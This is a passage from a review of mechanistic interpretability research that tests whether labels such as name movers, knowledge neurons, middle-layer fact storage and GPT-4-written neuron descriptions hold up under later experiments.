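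Results from other models support the change of name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that copy suppression helps with IOI in the Pythia models. Both names already have high scores before these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the more repeated name, "John". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found one negative head in GPT-2 medium that attends only to the second mention of the subject and lowers its score. That head was the most important one for getting the answer right. "Negative" therefore describes the heads' effect on one task in one model, and the effect is reversed in these other models.

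Wang and colleagues' idea about hedging may still explain why heads like 10.7 exist. Removing that head's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues list hedging as one of several possible reasons and don't choose between them.

### What compensates for missing name movers?

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, so that ablation alone would have made the name movers seem unimportant. The researchers then looked for the heads that contributed most to the output after the removal and labelled the top eight backup name movers.

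These eight heads have less in common than the label suggests. Before the removal, four of them already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. One copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Copy suppression accounts for part of the compensation. Removing the name movers lowers the score of "Mary" before heads 10.7 and 11.10, so these heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in later heads to these two, although neither is a backup name mover. The backup name movers attend less to a name when a name mover is copying it. When the name mover is removed, they attend to the name more and raise its score.

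It is still unclear which signal from an active name mover controls the backups. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the part of a name mover's output that predicts "Mary" from what later heads could read, most of the backups behaved much as before, so some other part of the output must control them. Wang and colleagues guessed that backups develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so copy suppression can't depend on it.

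"Backup name mover" describes what a head does in one kind of sentence when three other heads are missing, but the backups also have functions in the intact model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most heads in GPT-2 small have several roles. The researchers examined the ten features most closely tied to each head, and all ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. To check the method, they ran ordinary ablations on head 10.2, one of the eight backups. Of all the heads in its layer, it mattered most for copying digits, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses that begin "pic.twitter.com/".

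### A position signal that depends on "and"

Wang and colleagues knew that the induction heads send a position signal but not what it contains. The signal might have encoded the absolute position of the first "John" or its distance from the second. Kissane and colleagues found that it mostly concerns the word "and".

They used a sparse autoencoder to split the output of layer 5, which contains some of the circuit's induction heads, into features, then removed the features one at a time. Removing any one of three features noticeably reduced the logit difference. Each of the three responded to a repeated token whose earlier copy came just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal passed to later heads indicates which side of "and" the repeated name first appeared on.

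The researchers tested this without the autoencoder. They replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a sentence that had different names, an extra phrase at the start and another between the two mentions of the subject, but whose repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where removing those outputs gives 0%. When they instead kept the original sentence and changed only "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%. "And" may not be the whole signal, because 43% is well above zero and "alongside", a less usual word there, may disturb the model in other ways. But the first result is hard to explain if the heads encode absolute or relative position.

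The same study found that induction head 5.5, which belongs to the circuit, does induction after a single matching token, while induction head 5.1 in the same layer mostly needs two or more. When the researchers corrupted the second matching token in real text, 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. So "induction head" is accurate for 5.5 on repeated text, but the label doesn't describe how the head's output helps the model avoid a name in an IOI sentence.

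The order of the names affects the name movers too. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every sentence, and the circuits cluster by whether the opening clause mentions the indirect object first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"). Head 9.9 plays its role in both formats but uses different incoming signals. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding, since the formats differ in which side of "and" the indirect object is on. The clusters alone wouldn't prove that the model uses two mechanisms, because circuits can look different and still perform the same computation, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

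### Do S-inhibition heads discard every repeated name?

If the circuit simply discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the gift. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. The researchers had used the labels to predict this error before finding it, although they acknowledged that someone could have thought of the example without knowing the circuit.

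A forum post from August 2026, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm…*, reports that adding a second "Mary" barely lowers the model's accuracy. The test sentences have the form "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and the control sentences replace "Mary Park" with "Cedar Park". At the park's name, the duplicate-token heads gave more than half of their attention to the earlier "Mary", about as much as they give to a repeated subject. Yet across 128 pairs of sentences, the share of correct answers fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%. The S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to the second "John".

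The duplicate-token heads thus do detect duplicates, as labeled, even when the duplicate is irrelevant. The simple algorithm is a less accurate description, because the S-inhibition heads evidently don't act on every duplicate. Wang and colleagues listed these heads' attention patterns among the things they didn't understand. The post's tests measured only attention and answers, so they don't explain how the heads select a duplicate.

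The evidence is better for what the S-inhibition heads do with the signal they select. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a search for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last word can carry the answer from one prompt into another. In GPT-2 small, three of the four S-inhibition heads reached the threshold of 0.9, while no pair of heads scored above 0.466 and no single head above 0.073. The name movers aren't in the smallest set, which makes sense if they copy whichever name the S-inhibition heads leave them.

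### How much does the circuit leave out?

The circuit might omit heads that matter even if every label is accurate. When everything outside the circuit is replaced with averages, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller version without the backup and negative name movers came closer to the full model, falling short by 0.1 instead of 0.46. This kind of score therefore can't show whether the labels on those ten heads are right.

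Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later applied causal scrubbing to it. The first version of the test left all the MLPs unaltered, as the original study had done, and protected only the published connections between heads. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference. A second version also specified which routes through the MLPs could carry information, and the model kept only 22%. Results varied widely from sentence to sentence, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

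Part of the drop from 87% to 50% comes from replacing values with those from other sentences, which does more damage here than replacing them with averages. Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it lets the induction heads' correct output reach a name mover only along the published path, while the original test allowed any path. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but that the scores weren't low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. The circuit may be one of the best small sets of paths, with many other paths that matter but are hard to describe briefly. That reading seems fair, and it puts most of the error in the connections between the heads rather than in their labels.

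Averages can also hide sentences on which the circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 sentences that supplied replacement values, and compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's on all million pairs. The KL divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. For a circuit that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the average was 2.09 and the maximum 5.31.

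In many of the worst cases, the object given was a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only for romantic objects. Their data contained just eight objects, so others might cause failures too. The test is also harsher than the original one, because the replacement values often came from sentences about other places and objects, and the measure counts every change in the predicted words, including those unrelated to the two names. These failures are a good reason not to treat the circuit as a full account of the model's behaviour on such sentences, but they don't show that any particular head has the wrong label.

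Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the prompts so that the indirect object occurs two or three times, which should defeat an algorithm that discards repeated names. The model still used all 26 heads. The circuit on its own even did better than the whole model, but only because of how the test isolates it. The published circuit includes the duplicate-detecting heads only at the subject's second mention, and the test replaces their output with averages everywhere else. The isolated circuit can then flag the subject ("John") as a duplicate but not the indirect object ("Mary"). Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", where S2 stands for the subject's second mention. Their result supports the claim that the 26 heads matter on a wider range of prompts, but the circuit's high score on those prompts is weak evidence of how the intact model solves them.

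### The same roles in other tasks and models

Labels that describe only quirks of GPT-2 small on 15 sentence templates shouldn't help predict what happens in other models or tasks. Merullo and colleagues first reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, then studied a task with different wording and grammar. Each prompt in that task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

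Of the 32 heads that mattered most, 25 (78%) were the same for both tasks. In the colour task, the heads that detect duplicates detected the second mention of the object, and the mover heads that copy names in IOI copied colours. The inhibition heads were also active, but they attended to all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Another group, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, passed the movers information about which object the question referred to. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

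If inhibition heads steer the movers away from whatever they attend to, as their label implies, then making them attend to the two wrong colours should improve accuracy. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to those colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover gave 78.1%. The combined change caused no new mistakes, and the movers attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the account of IOI.

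This is probably the strongest result in favour of a label in the circuit, because the label predicted the effect of an intervention on a task that wasn't used to name the heads. It also shows that the S in "S-inhibition" is too specific, since these heads can inhibit attention to things other than the subject of a sentence. But the researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, which the model doesn't do on this task, so the experiment shows what the heads can do when given the right input.

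Tigges and colleagues tracked the roles through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the IOI task or just before. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period. Later in training, individual heads sometimes weakened in a role or lost it and others took it over, but the model kept solving the task in the same way. The claim that a model solves IOI with name movers can therefore stay true throughout training, even if a given head is a name mover for only part of it.

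Tigges and colleagues scored heads on behaviours that earlier work had already described, so their search wouldn't have identified a head with an unfamiliar role. They also note that researchers haven't established what name movers do across ordinary text.

Some of the circuit's other replications provide weaker evidence about the labels than they seem to, because they either confirm only that the heads matter or take their roles for granted. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) presents a new method for tracing paths through a model, which recovered the published circuit. *CircuitKIT* checks six discovery algorithms by comparing the heads they select with the published classes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published roles as a fixed test case for a theory about how models compensate for damage.

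### Outcomes for the seven classes

No later test has overturned any of the seven labels. The outcomes below are for GPT-2 small, with results from other models as supporting evidence. The S-inhibition heads are the hardest to classify because later work has changed the description of the signal they carry. However, their label refers only to their effect of reducing attention to the subject, and that part has held. The previous-token heads count as untested because the later studies assume their role in this circuit without testing it separately in GPT-2 small.

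| Class | What the original label says | Later finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Attend to the right name and copy it | Elhelo and Geva confirm name copying from the weights and find other functions. The movers that Merullo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 medium also copy colours. | Narrowed |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to | McDougall and colleagues show that head 10.7 suppresses copied predictions of all kinds, which explains 76.9% of its effect. | Revised |
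| Backup name movers | Copy the right name when the name movers are missing | McDougall and colleagues confirm the behaviour but not what triggers it. Kissane and colleagues find unrelated regular jobs in head 10.2. | Narrowed |
| S-inhibition heads | Make the name movers attend less to the subject | Merullo and colleagues use heads of this class to steer movers on another task. How they select a duplicate is unclear. | Held |
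| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that a token has occurred before | They also respond to an incidental "Mary" in a park's name, which hardly changes the answer. | Held |
| Induction heads | Find what followed an earlier copy of the current token and predict it | Kissane and colleagues confirm induction in head 5.5. In this circuit, the heads' output mostly signals on which side of "and" the repeated name first stood. | Narrowed |
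| Previous-token heads | Copy information about a token to the next position | Merullo and colleagues find the class in GPT-2 medium. | Untested |

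## Are facts stored in the neurons and layers said to store them?

The best-known labels for attention heads describe how they move information, while those for MLPs describe them as storing facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. One version, "knowledge neuron", assigns each fact to a handful of neurons. Another assigns facts to the model's middle MLP layers, without singling out neurons.

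Both versions combine two claims. The mediation claim is that information needed for the answer passes through the component, so interfering with the component changes the answer. The storage claim is that the component's weights contain the link between Ireland and Dublin. If a neuron only detected that a sentence was about Ireland, and later layers supplied "Dublin", the neuron would mediate the answer without storing the fact.

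### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, and treated its MLPs as a memory. In this memory, the inputs that activate a neuron act as the key, and the direction the neuron writes acts as the stored value.

In "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers", researchers looked for the neurons for a fact by giving BERT a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each neuron, they raised the activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin" to get a score. They kept every neuron that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. To weed out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words, they repeated the search with other wordings, about nine per relation,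 and kept only the neurons that most wordings shared.

The search left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because the researchers adjusted the last cutoff until the average fell between two and five. Setting a fact's neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation cut the probability by 1.5%. The selected neurons were also fairly specific, since two facts about different relations shared almost none.

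This is good evidence that the knowledge neurons mediate BERT's answers, but weaker evidence that they store the facts, a claim Dai and colleagues presented as a hypothesis. With those neurons set to zero, BERT still gave the right answer about 71% of its former probability, so most of the support for that answer must come from elsewhere.

### Tracing the Space Needle to Seattle

The second version of the label comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the probabilities for one example:

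1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal values. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but overwrite one internal value with the saved one, for example an MLP's output at the last token of "Needle". Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.
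4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the new probability. The difference is the tracing effect of the restored value.
5. Do this for every layer and every token, and average over many facts.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the subject, restoring the original MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring early states lost its effect when they held the later MLPs at their noisy values. So the answer seems to depend on what the middle MLPs do with the subject's name.

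They proposed that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention heads in later layers then copy to the end of the prompt. But tracing changes only activations, so it does not directly test whether the facts are stored in the weights. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which edits weights to rewrite a single fact.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a table that returns a value v for a key k. The key is the MLP's average internal activation at the end of "Space Needle", taken over many short texts. An optimiser finds a value that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME then changes the matrix:

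new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the update uses C to limit its effect on those keys, so that it disturbs other facts as little as possible.

In tests on 7,500 false statements, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. With an editor based on knowledge neurons, the new answer had the higher probability in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit. ROME also generalised best at the middle layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts.

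### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

That confirmation compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether it holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that trace most strongly to it.

Hase et al. (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced most strongly to layers outside the range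 that editing methods usually change, and ROME could still rewrite them.

The correlation is weak partly because ROME almost always succeeds. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variance in edit success, yet tracing still explained at most a further 3.2%.

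An edit can succeed away from the traced layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If one layer adds a strong enough signal for "Paris", it can override what five or ten other layers contribute towards "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", though they left this for others to test. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If that is right, a successful edit shows only that a layer *can* hold a fact, and is little evidence of where the model originally stored it.

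*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by studying 16 attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. It finds that evidence from editing can look very strong even when the claim about location clearly fails.

Tracing can also place the same fact in different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. This is only one fact, but the model's weights are the same whatever the wording, so at most one of these layers can be the single place where the model stores it.

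How well tracing identifies the best layers to edit varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing matched the best layers to edit almost perfectly in LLaDA (a rank correlation of 0.98). The correlation was 0.33 in Dream because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

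### Knowledge, or patterns of wording?

Niu, Liu and colleagues applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). BERT had to fill in a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those") before a noun. The search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. They were in the same upper layers as the neurons it finds for facts, and it isolated them about as neatly.

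Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" and "those" less likely, along with plural words that had not been used to find the neuron, such as "several" and "both". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing the number neurons also had a limited effect, reversing at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

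The discovery of grammar neurons shows that the search's filter for shared neurons keeps those linked to anything the prompts have in common. Different wordings of "The capital of Ireland is" share the word "Ireland" and the answer "Dublin" as well as the fact, so the neurons that remain may be linked only to those words. The same search could still find real fact neurons when given facts.

Niu and colleagues then tested ROME on changes of wording beyond ordinary paraphrase. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After an edit that changed the professional to see for a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of facts, ROME made the requested change at least 96% of the time but did much worse on reversed facts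 and synonyms. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

The failures on reversed facts are less damaging than those on synonyms. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME edits work in only one direction, and a fact can be stored in a form that allows lookup in only one direction, like the numbers in a phone book sorted by name. But if changing "toothache" to "tooth pain" brings back the old answer, the edit has changed what follows certain words and left the model's other ways of producing "dentist" intact.

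### The same tests on other models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. Early MLP layers mattered most in the GPT and LLaMA families, much as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers had the larger effect.

But when Choe and colleagues cut those attention layers out of the restored path, the effect barely fell, so two versions of the same method gave conflicting results. They resolved the conflict with a cruder test that zeroed each module's output across five neighbouring layers, and the results again pointed to attention. Where facts are recalled therefore depends on the kind of model.

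Qwen models have also provided the best recent evidence for single neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked in Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place across many prompts. They call these "entity cells". For 131 of 200 entities, reversing the sign of the top-ranked cell damaged recall of facts about that entity while largely sparing others. (Reversing the sign does more than remove the cell's contribution, since it also pushes the model in the opposite direction.)

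They also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average entity's representation, and switched on one person's cell. On questions the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the wrong cell. They chose the signal strength separately for each entity, which may have inflated the result. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested.

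The same cell usually responded to misspellings and translations of a name, so it isn't tied to one string of tokens. The model also used it for different questions about the same person. These findings suggest that the cell identifies who the question is about and that other parts of the model supply the fact. Yona and colleagues therefore describe the cells as access points.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found less support for the storage claim in the last MLP of GPT-2 small. Across 20 factual prompts, Dai and colleagues' method gave high scores to many of the same neurons, eight of which appeared for at least 16 prompts. If the neurons held separate facts, they should have differed between "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons push the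 model towards common words such as "the", and that the method mistakes influence for storage. The test covers one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the original BERT neurons store anything.

The choice of method affects which neuron gets the label. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking neurons while models copied a domain name or an IP address from the prompt. The causal ranking measured how much zeroing a neuron worsened the answer. The correlational ranking measured how well a neuron's activation indicated this kind of prompt. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of five models.

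Even a detector built on that neuron, which separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on the original data, did little better than chance (0.535, where 0.5 is chance) on records from another source. In three of the other models, the single-neuron detector fell below chance. Detectors built on whole attention heads scored at least 0.971. These "neurons" are single dimensions of a head's output, and the task is copying rather than recall, so the study doesn't test whether MLPs store facts. It shows, however, that a neuron can look responsible on one measure and dataset but not on another.

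### Mediation without proof of storage

The original work has a reasonable defence. ROME does change a model's output about a subject, whatever the reason, and Hase and colleagues never disputed that. They also credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the subject's last token. Locating neurons can also be useful in practice. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that an editor aimed at individual neurons outperformed editors that rely on causal tracing, though with some loss of fluency. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies*, which grades published claims, rates the evidence for knowledge neurons and ROME as "causally suggestive" and comments that a tool can work for the wrong reasons.

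The claim that middle MLP layers mediate factual recall has held in the GPT models it was made for, and it extends to LLaMA but not to Qwen. More than one method supports it. In both diffusion models, tracing agreed closely with a gradient-based score and with the results of knocking out the MLPs. The evidence supports a narrower claim for knowledge neurons, which shift the probability of an answer in BERT but seldom determine the answer. In GPT-2 small's last layer, the neurons that the same method selects mostly work against the right answer.

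I count the claim that knowledge neurons store facts as revised. Niu and colleagues describe these neurons as promoting words that usually go together. This explains why suppressing them makes "Dublin" less likely, and it also explains the grammar results, though their description is less well tested on facts than on grammar.

The claim that middle MLP layers store facts is best classed as untested, although many researchers have tried to test it and Barez and colleagues still describe MLPs as storing factual associations in their 2026 survey. The main evidence was that edits to those layers succeed, but edits also succeed at layers where tracing finds little of the fact.

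## Do labels written from example activations hold?

Researchers find knowledge neurons by starting with a fact and searching for the neurons that affect it. To produce most labels on neurons and sparse autoencoder features, they instead start with a component, collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and name what those passages have in common. When a language model does the naming, it is practical to apply this method to every neuron in a model.

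A label written from example activations describes when a component is active. It doesn't describe how the rest of the model uses that activity, although a name like "sentiment neuron" implies a function. So the label may misdescribe the activations, and even if it describes them correctly, it may be wrong about the component's function.

### A perfect score on ten passages

Suppose the five passages that most strongly activate a neuron are about violins, cellos and violas. A researcher labels the neuron "stringed instruments" and checks the label on those five passages and five random ones, which are about a tax form, a football match, a recipe, a storm and a court case. The neuron activates on the first five and not on the random ones, as the label predicts.

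She then collects 20 new passages about stringed instruments. The neuron fires on the 11 that mention violins or cellos but not on the nine about guitars, harps and banjos. Next she collects 20 passages that activate the neuron about half as strongly as the original five did. Eight mention a stringed instrument, and the other 12 are false positives about archery, because the neuron responds to bows of both kinds.

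The ten passages hid both errors because guitars and archers are rare in ordinary text. If a fraction p of passages mention an instrument played without a bow, the chance that five random passages include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

or about 0.5% when p is one in 1,000. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use this argument to show that a label can be wrong about half of the cases it covers and still be very likely to get a perfect score.

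### The sentiment neuron

One of the earliest well-known labels of this kind comes from a study of a recurrent network, which reads text in order and keeps a single running state. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte of text. They then trained simple classifiers to read sentiment from the 4,096 numbers in its state, and noticed that one of these numbers seemed to correspond directly to sentiment.

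On film reviews, this unit's values formed two clearly separate groups, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A simple threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the one unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated new reviews, the sentiment of the reviews matched the sign of the value, although the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences.

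Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained it. Accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On another dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it rose slightly, from 91.76% to 91.87%. A classifier using only the sentiment neuron scored 88.52% on that dataset. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each using 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most of these did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Having 100 inputs instead of one gave these classifiers an advantage, but the result still shows that information about sentiment is spread widely through the network.

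Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from a classifier built on the network, not from the network itself, so their result doesn't count against the steering experiment. When they retrained the network from scratch, they also found a similar neuron with positive and negative reversed. These results narrow the label. The neuron tracks sentiment and influences the text the network generates, but most of the network's information about sentiment is elsewhere.

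The sentiment neuron may also track the sentiment of recent words more than that of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test example from the Treebank, the accuracy of a classifier that read the network's final state fell to 52.17%. A classifier that read the average state over the whole text still scored 89.13%. Both classifiers used all the neurons, so these results are only indirect evidence about the sentiment neuron.

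Later work has looked for sentiment in directions, which can combine many neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that each of a range of models has a single direction that mostly captures sentiment, and that intervening along it changes the model's behaviour.

### Three labels for one BERT neuron

The sentiment neuron kept its meaning from one set of reviews to another, but Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's apparent meaning can change completely with the text. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

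To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The sets held the sentences that most activated a neuron, those that most activated a random direction in BERT's internal values, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Across four datasets, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

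The figure for random directions is the most damaging. They produce convincing labels as often as neurons do, even though nobody would expect BERT to use an arbitrary direction to represent a particular topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these convincing labels mainly to two facts about BERT. It represents similar sentences by similar values, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster found along a direction changes with the dataset.

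Some neurons did have a more general relation to particular words. In 27.0% of the neuron-word pairs tested on the novels, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The study mainly covers the last layer, where it uses one set of values per sentence, so its findings may not apply equally to labels based on individual tokens. Each of the three labels for neuron 221 is narrowed to the dataset it came from.

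### GPT-4 describes GPT-2's neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to label neurons and to check the labels. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on passages and the neuron's activations on them. It then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

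OpenAI, which published the work, acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. It also cautioned that even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar text, because it only describes a correlation. A description can also be correct about when a neuron activates without showing what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

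About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested a random sample of 300 of these. They looked for misses by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them in sentences. They looked for false alarms by searching a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and having GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

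On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the cases that fitted its description, and 50% of the cases it fired on fitted the description. The F1 score, which combines the two rates and equals 1 for a perfect label, averaged 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did capture some of their neurons' behaviour. The original scores did not predict which descriptions would do better (the correlation was −0.1), but all 300 were at least 0.8, which left little room for a correlation.

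Vague wording causes some of the trouble. More than 30% of the descriptions contain "related to", and it's unclear whether a neuron labeled "pizza and related food items" should fire on lasagne. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so vagueness alone can't explain the errors.

Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their descriptions suggest. If certain neurons carry the year, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from "2024" to "2001". They made such swaps in tasks such as changing verb tense and naming capital cities, choosing the neurons whose descriptions matched the relevant concept with the highest scores.

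On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen from GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as swapping random ones, though the descriptions did somewhat better than chance for numbers. Swapping neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test sentences had far more effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. So some neurons did hold the information, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them.

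Swapping a single neuron didn't change the answer in any task tested. This isn't strong evidence against any particular description, since a neuron could contribute a little to a job it shares with hundreds of others. But the tests provide almost no support for the descriptions as claims about the role each neuron plays.

### Good scores for a random network

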